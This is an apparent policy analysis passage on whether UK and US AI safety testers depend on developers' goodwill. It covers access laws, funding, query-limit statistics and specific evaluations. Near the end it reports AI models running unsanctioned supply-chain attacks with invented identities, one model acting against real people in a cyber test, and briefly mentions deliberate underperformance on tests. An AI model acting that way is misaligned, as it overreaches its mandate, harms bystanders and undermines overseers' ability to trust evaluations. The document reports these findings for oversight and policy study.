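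This result should make critics more careful about claiming that industry dominates the evidence. It applies less well to model testing, where the developer shares information in private and no university has a rival account of the unreleased model. Good information can also be hard to separate from advocacy. The former congressional staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former government cybercrime officials, who gave Congress both useful help and points that suited the company. An AI evaluator hearing from a developer's engineers has to separate the two as well, often with nobody else to ask.

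### A shared outlook

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture can occur without corruption. *Both eyes open* (2023) suggests one way this can happen. The people qualified to work for a regulator are often those qualified to work in the industry, and this can lead to group-think about what the risks are. For instance, evaluators and engineers with the same training might all agree, without feeling any pressure, that biological weapons deserve months of testing and that effects on employment deserve none.

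The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed put more weight on status. One said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as "old" and present "the builders" as the people who really understand AI. Some officials may also want to be close to a fashionable chief executive. But no interviewee suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry the way Kwak believed financial regulators had identified with banks.

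Shared expertise is also hard to distinguish from shared bias. Companies have funded positions for technical staff in Congress, and a former staffer told Wei and colleagues that more technical expertise sometimes makes offices less likely to adopt the most extreme forms of regulation. This could be industry influence, but it is just as possible that the new staff understood which proposals would not work. To count it as distortion, a critic would have to show that the rejected proposals were better for the public.

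### Borrowed credibility and the demand for regulation

A company that lets a government test its model can tell customers and legislators that it did so, even if nobody publishes the results. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, said that testing frontier models does nothing "for real safety" and predicted that companies would use it to protect their profits. The claim about safety is too strong, since the 2025 tests uncovered security flaws, but the prediction is more plausible because a company can fix a flaw and also advertise its cooperation.

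In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Yew and Judge use the title phrase to describe technologies that companies present as protective but that also shape the terms of regulatory oversight. Tran and colleagues summarise the paper as arguing that technical claims about safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. Critics of voluntary testing can extend this argument to government institutes. A minister who can point to AISI's tests has an answer when people ask what the government is doing about AI, so a law seems less urgent. Proposing one may also annoy the companies whose cooperation makes the tests possible. The institute also has a reason not to call publicly for powers that its suppliers oppose.

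Wei and colleagues heard a similar concern about companies' safety policies and their voluntary 2023 White House commitments. An executive at an American think tank said such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. If legislators start from what companies already do, the resulting law may demand little more.

Dependence on industry could explain Britain's delay in passing the binding rules that Labour promised, but so could other factors, including a crowded legislative timetable and a fear of driving investment away. Voluntary testing can also increase the demand for regulation. British MPs used AISI's experience to show that voluntary access was unreliable, and a frightening test result gives ministers a new reason to act. By September 2026, after years of voluntary testing, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory evaluation.

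The concern is reasonable, but nobody has shown that it describes what happened. Evidence could come from cabinet papers or ministers' letters that cite AISI's voluntary access as a reason to postpone a bill.

### Replies to the critics

Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, which he defines as the use of regulations by organisations with economic or political power to enrich themselves unjustly. This is a problem for critics who want to replace voluntary testing with a regulator, although it does not justify dependence on companies. Companies would gain much more from capturing a body that can block a competitor's model than from capturing AISI.

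Others take the argument further. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and would rather rely on general law than on new AI rules. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in the old story of Baptists and bootleggers, in which Baptists campaign to ban alcohol sales for moral reasons and bootleggers quietly profit from the ban.

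Evidence that AI companies are seeking this kind of advantage is limited. Only three interviewees in Wei and colleagues' study discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and most were more worried about weak or absent rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which opposes a central government regulator, says the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for such barriers in recent decades. A captured AI regulator might therefore be too lenient, which is what critics already fear from a dependent tester. Metcalf's warning is a good reason to design a regulator carefully, but it does not show that the voluntary system is safer.

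Another reply is that developers need a tester whom people believe. A favourable report is useful to a developer only if the tester might have published an unfavourable one. If a developer withdrew access after every criticism, people would soon stop believing its tester. If developers understand this, p is low and evaluators have less to fear than they think.

A company's interest in having a credible tester is a fair reason to doubt that it would retaliate visibly. The argument is weaker when evaluators hold back without being asked, because the tester still looks independent to the public and the company gains credibility while avoiding criticism. That interest also has a limit, since a developer about to release its most important product might rather lose AISI's good opinion than have AISI publish a finding that stops the sale.

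A more basic difficulty is that a charge of capture can fit any outcome. If AISI publishes nothing about a model, critics can say it was afraid. If it publishes mild criticism, they can say it softened the report. If it publishes severe criticism, they can say the company allowed it so that the tests would look independent.

Research on capture has a similar problem. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and identified 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, only 11 of which contained none. They want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. But the list runs from bribery to "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", so anyone who reads much news about AI policy would probably come across at least one of them.

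Two people labelled each article separately. Before discussing their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from a collection compiled by researchers, but in only 3% of the 75 from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues say that they do not measure the extent of capture, and their list has no entry for supplying models or computing to a public tester. The study is useful as a catalogue of tactics to look for, but its 249 instances do not show that any particular body has changed its findings.

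Companies can also allege capture themselves. The forum post *reverse regulatory capture* uses that phrase for the tactic of complaining about capture in order to oppose regulation. Wei and colleagues also doubt that some corporate warnings about capture are sincere, and cite research on Boston, where talk of capture helped legitimise deregulation of the ride-for-hire industry.

### What would count against the critics

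Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match a group's wishes even if the group has not captured the regulator. A lenient report on an AI model likewise proves little about capture, because the model may be safe. Critics should therefore say in advance what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

The best evidence against these claims would come from an independent team that retested several models after AISI had examined them. The claim that dependence changes AISI's findings would be weaker if AISI had already published the serious faults the team found, or had explained why security required keeping them secret. It would be weaker still if AISI kept publishing such faults after a developer had cut off its access. AISI found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested by May 2026, which already counts against the view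 that a dependent tester cannot report bad news, although outsiders still do not know what it chose to leave out.

The American center needs no permission to test Chinese open-weight models, so it depends less on DeepSeek than on OpenAI. But if its reports were harsher on DeepSeek, national rivalry could explain the difference as easily as dependence could.

Internal records would be more informative. If evaluators' drafts matched the published reports, and evaluators had not cut back their test plans to match the access companies offered, critics would have to drop much of their argument about influence as well. A shared outlook would be harder to rule out, because questions that evaluators never thought of would not appear in their drafts.

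Critics may object that outsiders cannot get these records. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before regulating can make it harder to gather the evidence regulators need. That is a good reason for a government to guard against distortion before anyone has proved it, but the missing records are not themselves proof. The British government could ask an auditor with security clearance to compare AISI's drafts with its published reports, if its agreements with developers allow it.

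## The case for legal powers and independent funding

A third group accepts that public testers need developers' models and engineers, but argues that a company should not be able to choose whether a government tests its model, who runs the test or whether the tester gets paid. Supporters propose a legal right to test and funding that no single developer can cut off.

Legal powers and independent funding solve different problems. More money would not give AISI a right to test unreleased models, and the American center could do little with such a right if it could not pay people to run the tests.

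### What British MPs proposed

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the British case for legal powers in *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689), published on 18 November 2026. The committee had opened its inquiry five weeks earlier with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who told it they had left over safety concerns. The MPs put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then heard from AISI, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

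Besides the missing right of access, the MPs found that nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims. Britain also has no rule requiring developers to produce safety evidence before release or to report incidents, and no power to restrict or halt a deployment. If Parliament passed only a right of access, AISI could find a dangerous fault in a model but could only ask the developer not to release it.

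The MPs wrote that no single approach would be enough and suggested that Britain may need five: targeted laws against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm could partly serve as an access right, because a developer that had turned away the public tester might find it harder to persuade a court that it had taken proper care. But the court would hear the case after the harm, so the duty is no substitute for a test before release.

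Parliament would also have to decide who holds the new powers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) pointed out that many British regulators deal with some AI harms, but no single body coordinates them. AISI is the obvious candidate, but the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues against giving it regulatory powers. The think tank fears that AISI would lose the trust it now has, and would instead make it an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers. AISI would then develop test methods and support outside assessments of developers' safety practices.

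The think tank also wants a narrow, flexible bill that delegates technical decisions, including those about model access. AI changes quickly enough to justify this. The drawback is that officials would negotiate the most contested part of the law with developers after Parliament had voted.

### The government's answer so far

The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, so its formal reply to the MPs is due in January 2027. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, hinted at what it may contain, telling the committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

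On 29 November AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who read two passages aloud to a committee of senior MPs the next day. In the first, the directors warned that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development. In the second, they said they believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it. They did not ask for legal powers, guaranteed access or money in either passage, but their warning strengthens the case for all three, because a tester that is falling behind needs more time with each model.

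Burnham then proposed four principles for international discussion, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). One was independent verification by experts who can check whether developers are managing risks and who might work inside the companies' laboratories. An expert working inside Anthropic could see training runs and internal tests that AISI never sees. But Anthropic could take away her building pass, her computer account and her colleagues' cooperation, which makes legal protection more important. Burnham did not say who would employ these experts or what they could publish.

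The right to publish matters separately from access. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions protect real security secrets, and an access law would have to specify who decides which ones do.

A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, warning that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). His position is compatible with Burnham's if verification comes through an international agreement, and *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, called on nations to act together. But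 AISI's tests will stay voluntary until such an agreement exists.

### How the European Union's powers work

The EU has already passed a law of the kind the British MPs want. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the calculations a computer performs. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

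If the Commission doubts that a developer is complying, it usually starts by requesting documents. Under Article 91, it can demand the technical documents the developer must keep and any further information it needs. The demand must state the reason, the deadline and the fines for wrong or misleading answers.

Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office test the model itself when the documents do not settle whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. The office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. It can also appoint outside experts to run the test.

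A scientific panel of independent experts can start this process. The Commission chooses the members, who must not have ties to any provider of AI systems. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert", which is one of the grounds for an evaluation. The Commission can also use its own powers to get information the panel needs. A volunteer panel in Britain or the United States can only ask the developer for internal documents.

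After an evaluation, the Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer that breaks the rules or refuses to provide information or access. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if turnover is below €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

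The duties on developers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short to judge them by their results.

Unlike AISI, which routinely tries to test important models before release, the European Commission needs a particular reason to test one. Developers can release a model without the Commission's approval. If the Commission begins with documents, consults the board and then asks for access, a test could easily start after the public is using the model.

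A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, partly fills this gap. It says that developers of models with possible systemic risks need to give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). This makes the in-kind contribution close to a duty for companies that sign, since they cannot decide month to month whether to give evaluators access. But signing is voluntary, and Meta refused when the code came out in 2025. The Act itself does not explicitly call for audits of how companies evaluate their models, as Fortune also noted.

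### The American bill

The bill that the House science committee approved in June 2026 would establish the American center in law. So far the center has existed at the discretion of the commerce secretary, who changed its name and mission in 2025 without a vote in Congress. If the bill became law, a future secretary would find it much harder to abolish or redirect the center.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year for six years, or $120 million in total. An authorisation permits spending but does not provide the money, so Congress would still have to appropriate it each year and could appropriate less. Even the full $20 million is about a quarter of what the Institute for Progress thinks the center needs.

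Putting a testing center into law does not by itself require companies to submit their models. That would take a separate legal duty, such as the mandatory evaluation OpenAI has proposed. Without one, the center would have a more secure future but would depend on developers as much as it does now.

### The clearinghouse proposal

Some American reformers doubt that a government agency can be independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, cites *Loper Bright*, in which the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies when a law is ambiguous, and *Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case about the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Garcia and Siegel Singh expect neutral technical oversight by independent agencies to erode, so they want private auditors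 to do the testing and the government to oversee the auditors.

Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditing firms against minimum standards. Developers that joined the scheme would pay a fee, which would help new auditors enter the market. When a developer needed an audit, the clearinghouse would choose the firm.

The last step, having the clearinghouse assign the work, is the most valuable. An auditor chosen by its client has a reason to please that client, even if a public board has licensed the auditor, because the client can hire someone else next year. If the clearinghouse assigns the work, the auditor can write a harsh report without risking its next job. Economists tried a similar rule on auditors of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, with encouraging results.

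A rival plan from Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, relies more on competition. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes that the government set safety standards and that licensed expert bodies compete to check whether AI systems meet them. Developers would opt in to gain public trust and legal clarity. The expert bodies could compete by being lenient, so the plan would need either strict supervision of them or an assignment rule like the clearinghouse's.

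Developers can stay out of both schemes. The Federation of American Scientists chose an opt-in fee, and a developer that expects a bad audit has the most reason to decline. Developers may join for legal clarity, particularly if it protects them from lawsuits, but protection generous enough to attract a reckless developer could also leave its victims without compensation. A law could avoid this problem by making the audit compulsory and letting the clearinghouse choose the auditor. None of these schemes would directly help AISI or the American center, but a public body could use the same assignment rule when it hires outside testers.

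### Who pays and who can stop paying

A public tester could draw on general taxation, a compulsory levy on developers or a fund shared by several developers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes the shared fund. An independent nonprofit would run it, partly because competitors that pool their money can run into antitrust law, and industry and civil society would advise. Assessors would have to show a red-teaming record and good internal security, and would use approved methods that could change with the technology.

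| Source of money | Who pays | Who selects the evaluator | Who can stop payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Taxpayers | The public body, or the minister above it | The legislature or the government, at each budget |
| Compulsory levy | Developers, at a rate the law fixes | The public body | The legislature, by changing the law |
| Pooled fund | Developers that join, and any other donors | The nonprofit, under its published criteria | Any member, for its own share |
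| Clearinghouse with an opt-in fee | Developers that join | The clearinghouse | Any developer that leaves the scheme |

If five developers split AISI's annual £66 million equally, each would pay £13.2 million. In a pooled fund, an angry developer could leave, cutting the budget by a fifth. AISI would survive, but its director might hesitate to anger a second developer. Under a levy, the same developer would still owe the money and could dispute only the amount.

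A levy on AI developers would work better if it were based on revenue or spending on computing rather than profit. The EU charges the largest online platforms a yearly fee for supervising them under the Digital Services Act, and caps it at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income. Under a similar cap, a fast-growing AI developer that was losing money would pay nothing. If the levy were based on revenue, however, the biggest developer might pay half the tester's budget, which would give the tester an interest in that developer's commercial success. A minimum payment for every developer and a ceiling on any one company's share would reduce this problem, and funding the tester through taxation instead would avoid it.

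Taxation is also the easiest source to defend in public. The sums are small for a government, and nobody can say that the companies bought the result. But a finance ministry has many other uses for £66 million. A levy is easier to protect from cuts and charges the companies whose products create the need for testing, but over time it can make those companies look like the tester's customers. The US Food and Drug Administration has faced that complaint for decades because it collects fees from drug makers.

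### Developers abroad

Reynolds's warning is the most serious objection to a British access law. Most leading developers are foreign, so Britain's main leverage over them is their wish to sell there. Britain could require any company to let AISI test an advanced model before selling it in the country. The EU's AI Act relies on the same principle and applies to foreign developers that put a model on the EU market.

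But Britain has fewer than 70 million people, while the EU has about 450 million, and even the EU sometimes loses products. In 2024 Meta withheld an image-capable Llama model from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. A developer that thought a British test was slow or intrusive might release its model in Britain months late, or not at all. That would harm the British businesses and consumers the law was meant to protect.

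The risk of driving companies away depends on how demanding the test is. A company would lose much less from a two-week test by an institute it already works with than from leaving a large market. It would lose even less if Britain accepted tests already run by the Americans or the EU, as long as AISI saw the full results. A licence that took six months would justify Reynolds's fears. But he has not explained why a modest testing duty would drive companies away when several of them already give AISI similar access for nothing.

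An access right would not have fully solved the problem of September 2026 either. OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced a British law that conflicted with a White House request. They might have used the law as a polite reason to refuse the request, though the White House has other ways to press an American company. Or they might have delayed their British releases. National law is weakest when two governments disagree about who should see a model, so an agreement between Britain and the United States would be worth more than a statute in either country.

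British law can cover some of the work, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American. A right to inspect models before any release could apply directly to the company, including to models it uses internally and never sells. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest another response: AISI could prove its worth beyond its relationships with leading developers, for example by doing more work on open-weight models. That would make AISI less vulnerable, but ministers would not learn from it what the next closed model can do.

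### Reluctant cooperation

A developer can obey an access law and still be unhelpful. It might offer a slow connection to the model, answer questions through lawyers and send thousands of documents. It might also submit an early version and keep training it, so that AISI would test a version that is never released.

Careful drafting can prevent some of this. Regulations could require developers to provide a version without safeguards and a minimum number of working days for testing. The developer could also give AISI a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes whenever the weights change. If the released model had a different fingerprint, the developer would have to explain what it had altered. Engineers' frank explanations would still be voluntary, so the law should set a minimum and allow companies to offer more. Companies that now exceed the minimum might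 start to do only what it requires. That would be a loss when they would otherwise have helped more, but would matter less when they would otherwise have offered nothing.

A related fear is that companies will stop confiding in a tester with legal powers. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as already in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Letting another regulator fine companies for refusing a test, but not for the faults it reveals, could reduce this risk. An engineer who admitted to a weakness would then expose her employer only to a repair bill and perhaps a delay. Companies would still be cautious with a body that could halt a release, but acting on what the tester learns requires accepting some loss of candour.

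### Political pressure

A testing body that no longer depends on developers' goodwill may depend on a minister's instead. The US government fired the American center's director in April 2026, even though the center was publicly funded. A government that wants investment from AI companies can put pressure on its own institute more directly than the companies can, by cutting the institute's budget or moving its staff.

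Governments have long used fixed terms, multi-year budgets and independent boards to protect statisticians and auditors from this kind of pressure. AISI could have all three under the Tony Blair Institute's arm's-length model. A levy would also help, provided ministers could not lower the rate after an embarrassing report. American reformers have fewer options if the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies, which is why Garcia and Siegel Singh would have private auditors do the testing. But the clearinghouse that would accredit these auditors and assign them to companies would be a federal body, so a president who controlled it could choose who makes those decisions.

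## Whether control of model access shapes the findings

Britain has no law on access to AI models, so developers set most of the conditions under which AISI tests their closed models. A developer chooses which version AISI gets, when it gets it, and how much it can use it. The developer also decides which safeguards to switch off and what to explain, and it may read the report before the public does. Any of these conditions could keep a danger out of the findings. AISI has published enough about a recent test of an OpenAI model to show where each one applied.

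### One test from agreement to publication

From 10 to 13 November 2026, AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, try to break into a simulated network called Zero Energy. The network, which AISI calls a cyber range, is modelled on that of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

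In an earlier cyber range, the AI Security Institute planted a weak route for models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The accompanying paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the aim as testing whether a model can discover and exploit a way in by itself.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The run that made headlines, at just over five hours, was the fastest.

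AISI disclosed the test's limits. The range had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether the models would escape notice on a live network. The range was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. AISI also made a setup error that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it intended. They had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker who had already broken into the network would. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that AISI nevertheless described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks the models can probably do more.

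OpenAI had to agree to these arrangements before the test could start, and it chose which version of the model AISI received. A developer can keep training a model after handing over a copy. OpenAI told the Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for risky cybersecurity requests and extra vetting for users who want broader access. These measures hardly affect a test of what the model can do with its safeguards off, but they would matter a great deal in a test of the safeguards.

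The dates also mattered. OpenAI published its own safety document for the model on 17 November, four days after AISI's test ended. Four days may be enough to adjust a filter but is probably not enough to retrain a model. It also limits how many runs testers can complete. Six typical GPT-6.2 Astra runs fit into four days if run one after another, but only two typical GPT-6 Astra runs do. AISI must have had several runs going at once to complete 12, so it needed permission to use the model heavily, as well as to use it at all. Money was a minor obstacle, since 12 runs at the median price cost about $2,000.

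AISI disabled the model's cyber safeguards for the test, so the test measured the model's ability and not its refusals. AISI warned that the results therefore do not show how the public version behaves.

A company's internal information affects a test less visibly. A tester who knows which attacks worked in the company's own trials can start with those, as testers did in the 2025 joint projects. Without that information, she can only look for dangers she thinks of on her own.

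Review of the draft report is the last stage a developer can control. A company that sees a draft may correct errors, ask for the removal of details that would help attackers, or press for gentler wording, and readers of the final report cannot tell which of these happened. Reports also tend to reach readers late. AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch, so the early test was useful before release only to OpenAI and the British government.

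### How deep the access goes

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses three levels, which other researchers had proposed, to describe how much of a model testers can see. The report comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

With black-box access, a tester can only send questions, read the answers and consult basic documentation. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. It can also include permission to train the model further on the tester's own examples, and more detail about how the developer trained it and made it safe. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, the training data and the developer's internal test results.

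Each level of access lets a tester answer questions that she couldn't answer at the level below. A black-box tester can try only a limited number of inputs, and her own assumptions shape which ones she tries. The computer scientist Stephen Casper and his colleagues argue that she may also misjudge why a model behaved as it did, because she knows too little about its design.

A model with its safeguards removed does not fit the scale well. The developer makes the change and the tester then sends ordinary questions, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) gets some of the benefit of deep access without touching the weights, but it has to trust the developer about what was removed. If the model keeps refusing dangerous requests, AISI will notice that a safeguard is still on. A copy that performs worse than it could would be harder to detect, though AISI has evaluated ten methods of detecting deliberate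 underperformance.

Governments have not settled how much access is enough. The EU's code of practice commits signatories to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but Hurel and colleagues found no agreement on what "sufficient" means. A company could offer four days of black-box queries and believe it had complied.

### What a query limit does to a clean result

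If AISI asks a model for help with a weapon 300 times and the model refuses every time, AISI can conclude that the model rarely helps, but the number of attempts limits how low a rate it can establish.

If the model's true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Any higher failure rate would probably have produced at least one failure. For small p, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

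| Independent trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing a fault that appears once in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Almost nil |

If users made a million dangerous requests, a model with a failure rate at the 1% bound would help with 10,000 of them, while a model with a rate of 0.01% would help with 100. When a developer allows only 300 queries, the tester's 1% bound is still valid, but she can't establish a tighter one. The harm comes when a minister takes "no failures in testing" to mean that the model is safe.

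The calculation fails when the trials are not independent. For example, the 300 attempts might be 30 requests, each repeated ten times, and a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. If every repeat gave the same result, the test would amount to 30 trials, and the bound would be 10%. With a correlation of 0.5 between repeats, the 300 attempts are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the bound is about 5.5%. The bound also applies only to requests like the ones in the test. A determined attacker will look for wording that works, and testing 30,000 polite questions provides little evidence about whether such wording exists.

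Query limits weaken unfavourable findings about a model much less than favourable ones. A single success is enough to show that a model can break into a network, and GPT-6.2 Astra did it 12 times out of 12. By the same reasoning, its true success rate on that range is probably at least 78%. If GPT-5.6 Sol had failed 12 independent runs, its true success rate could still have been as high as 22%. A developer's limits are therefore more likely to cause evaluators to miss a danger than to report one that doesn't exist, and extensive access matters most for favourable reports.

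Even the 78% applies only to Zero Energy as AISI set it up. All the runs used the same network with the same configuration error, so they cannot show how often the model would break into a different company.

For models that work on long tasks, the amount of work allowed in each attempt matters as much as the number of attempts. The AI Security Institute (AISI) showed in 2026 that raising the cap on an agent's computing changes its measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast AI seems to be improving. Its researchers had already found, with the testing company Irregular, that larger computing budgets led to more successes on cyber tasks. A failure under a tight cap may therefore result from the cap rather than the model's limits. AISI noted, for example, that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more text to work with or different prompts.

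However, testers often set these caps themselves to save money. AISI has released a tool that continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are already precise, which helps testers make better use of a fixed allowance. To blame a developer for a danger that testing missed, a critic would have to show that AISI wanted a bigger allowance and the developer refused.

### Access granted, refused and delayed

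In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. That August the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covering major new models before and after their release. By the end of the year the two institutes had published joint evaluations of two models they had tested before release, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

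MPs found gaps in AISI's access in the same year. Companies seem to have refused that access, since their consent was the only permission AISI lacked. Their reasons matter for the critics' case but can't be inferred from the gaps alone, which would be the same whether a company feared theft, had a launch deadline to meet or disliked AISI's last report.

In May 2026 the American center, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before release and for research. Including OpenAI and Anthropic, it had agreements with five large developers. CAISI said it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. The announcement did not include testing periods, model versions or publication rights, so outsiders could not tell whether the new terms were better for the testers. That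 same month, AISI announced a collaboration with Microsoft.

Vetting under the June 2026 executive order can last up to 30 days, which is long by recent standards. In that time, a tester could complete 16 typical GPT-6 Astra runs one after another, compared with two in four days, or run a study with human volunteers that would not fit into a week. Because the vetting is voluntary, however, a developer can offer a shorter period, such as ten days, or no access.

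In September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked for new models to be held back from AISI. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. According to Stan, an American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had launched several models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which Kelly listed among those affected.

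On paper, the White House wanted a delay rather than a ban. But if the American review takes 30 days and the company releases the model the next day, AISI has no time to test it before release. The 2024 promise to share access between the two institutes did not help, because the government behind one of them was asking for the delay.

The public evidence suggests that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of pressure from the US government, not because it resented a report. The distinction matters because retaliation would have given critics their clearest example of a developer punishing a tester. In its announcement, Anthropic limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to expand access to international partners. Bloomberg reported that the government had earlier in the year blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign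 national, so the company had good reason to take even a request seriously.

Later events also fit this explanation. The Straits Times noted that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately answered Reuters' questions about the reversal reported in October. But a month later AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before release, so OpenAI was evidently willing to share its next major model once the government no longer objected. If OpenAI had been using the request as an excuse, it would probably have found another one.

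The September episode therefore does not show a company retaliating against a critical tester. The 2024 refusals might show retaliation if the companies' reasons ever became public.

### Bad news that AISI published

On 28 September, four days after Politico reported the White House request, AISI published an unflattering result about an OpenAI model. This is evidence that fear of losing access did not govern what AISI published, because such fear should have made it especially careful at that time.

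The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra before its release to see whether it would attack targets that nobody had told it to attack. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) explains that other AI systems had recently done this to real targets during security tests. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. To avoid harming anyone, AISI used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario.

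In simulations run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6 Astra invented false identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. It carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the simulations and made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). AISI had switched off the filters designed to block such behaviour, so the figure measures what the model attempts, not how often the public version would succeed.

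This result is stronger evidence against the critics than the December report, although that report was more dramatic. OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of its risk scale, two weeks before AISI published its result, which supported that rating. A report that a model is exceptionally good at hacking may alarm the public, but it does not contradict the company, and some customers will take it as a recommendation. By contrast, a report that a model attacks bystanders without instructions is bad for business.

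Critics should want to test whether the AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps publishing faults after a developer has cut off its access. A finding about Anthropic comes even closer to that test. In the summer of 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. On 23 October, about a month after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, AISI published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in that incident.

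The example is imperfect. The reported reversal had come 12 days earlier, so AISI may already have expected its access to return. It would also have struggled to keep quiet about an incident that affected outsiders. The incident was as embarrassing for AISI, whose test it was, as for Anthropic. Still, an institute desperate to please Anthropic could have stopped at the first incident report and left the company to examine the model's motives.

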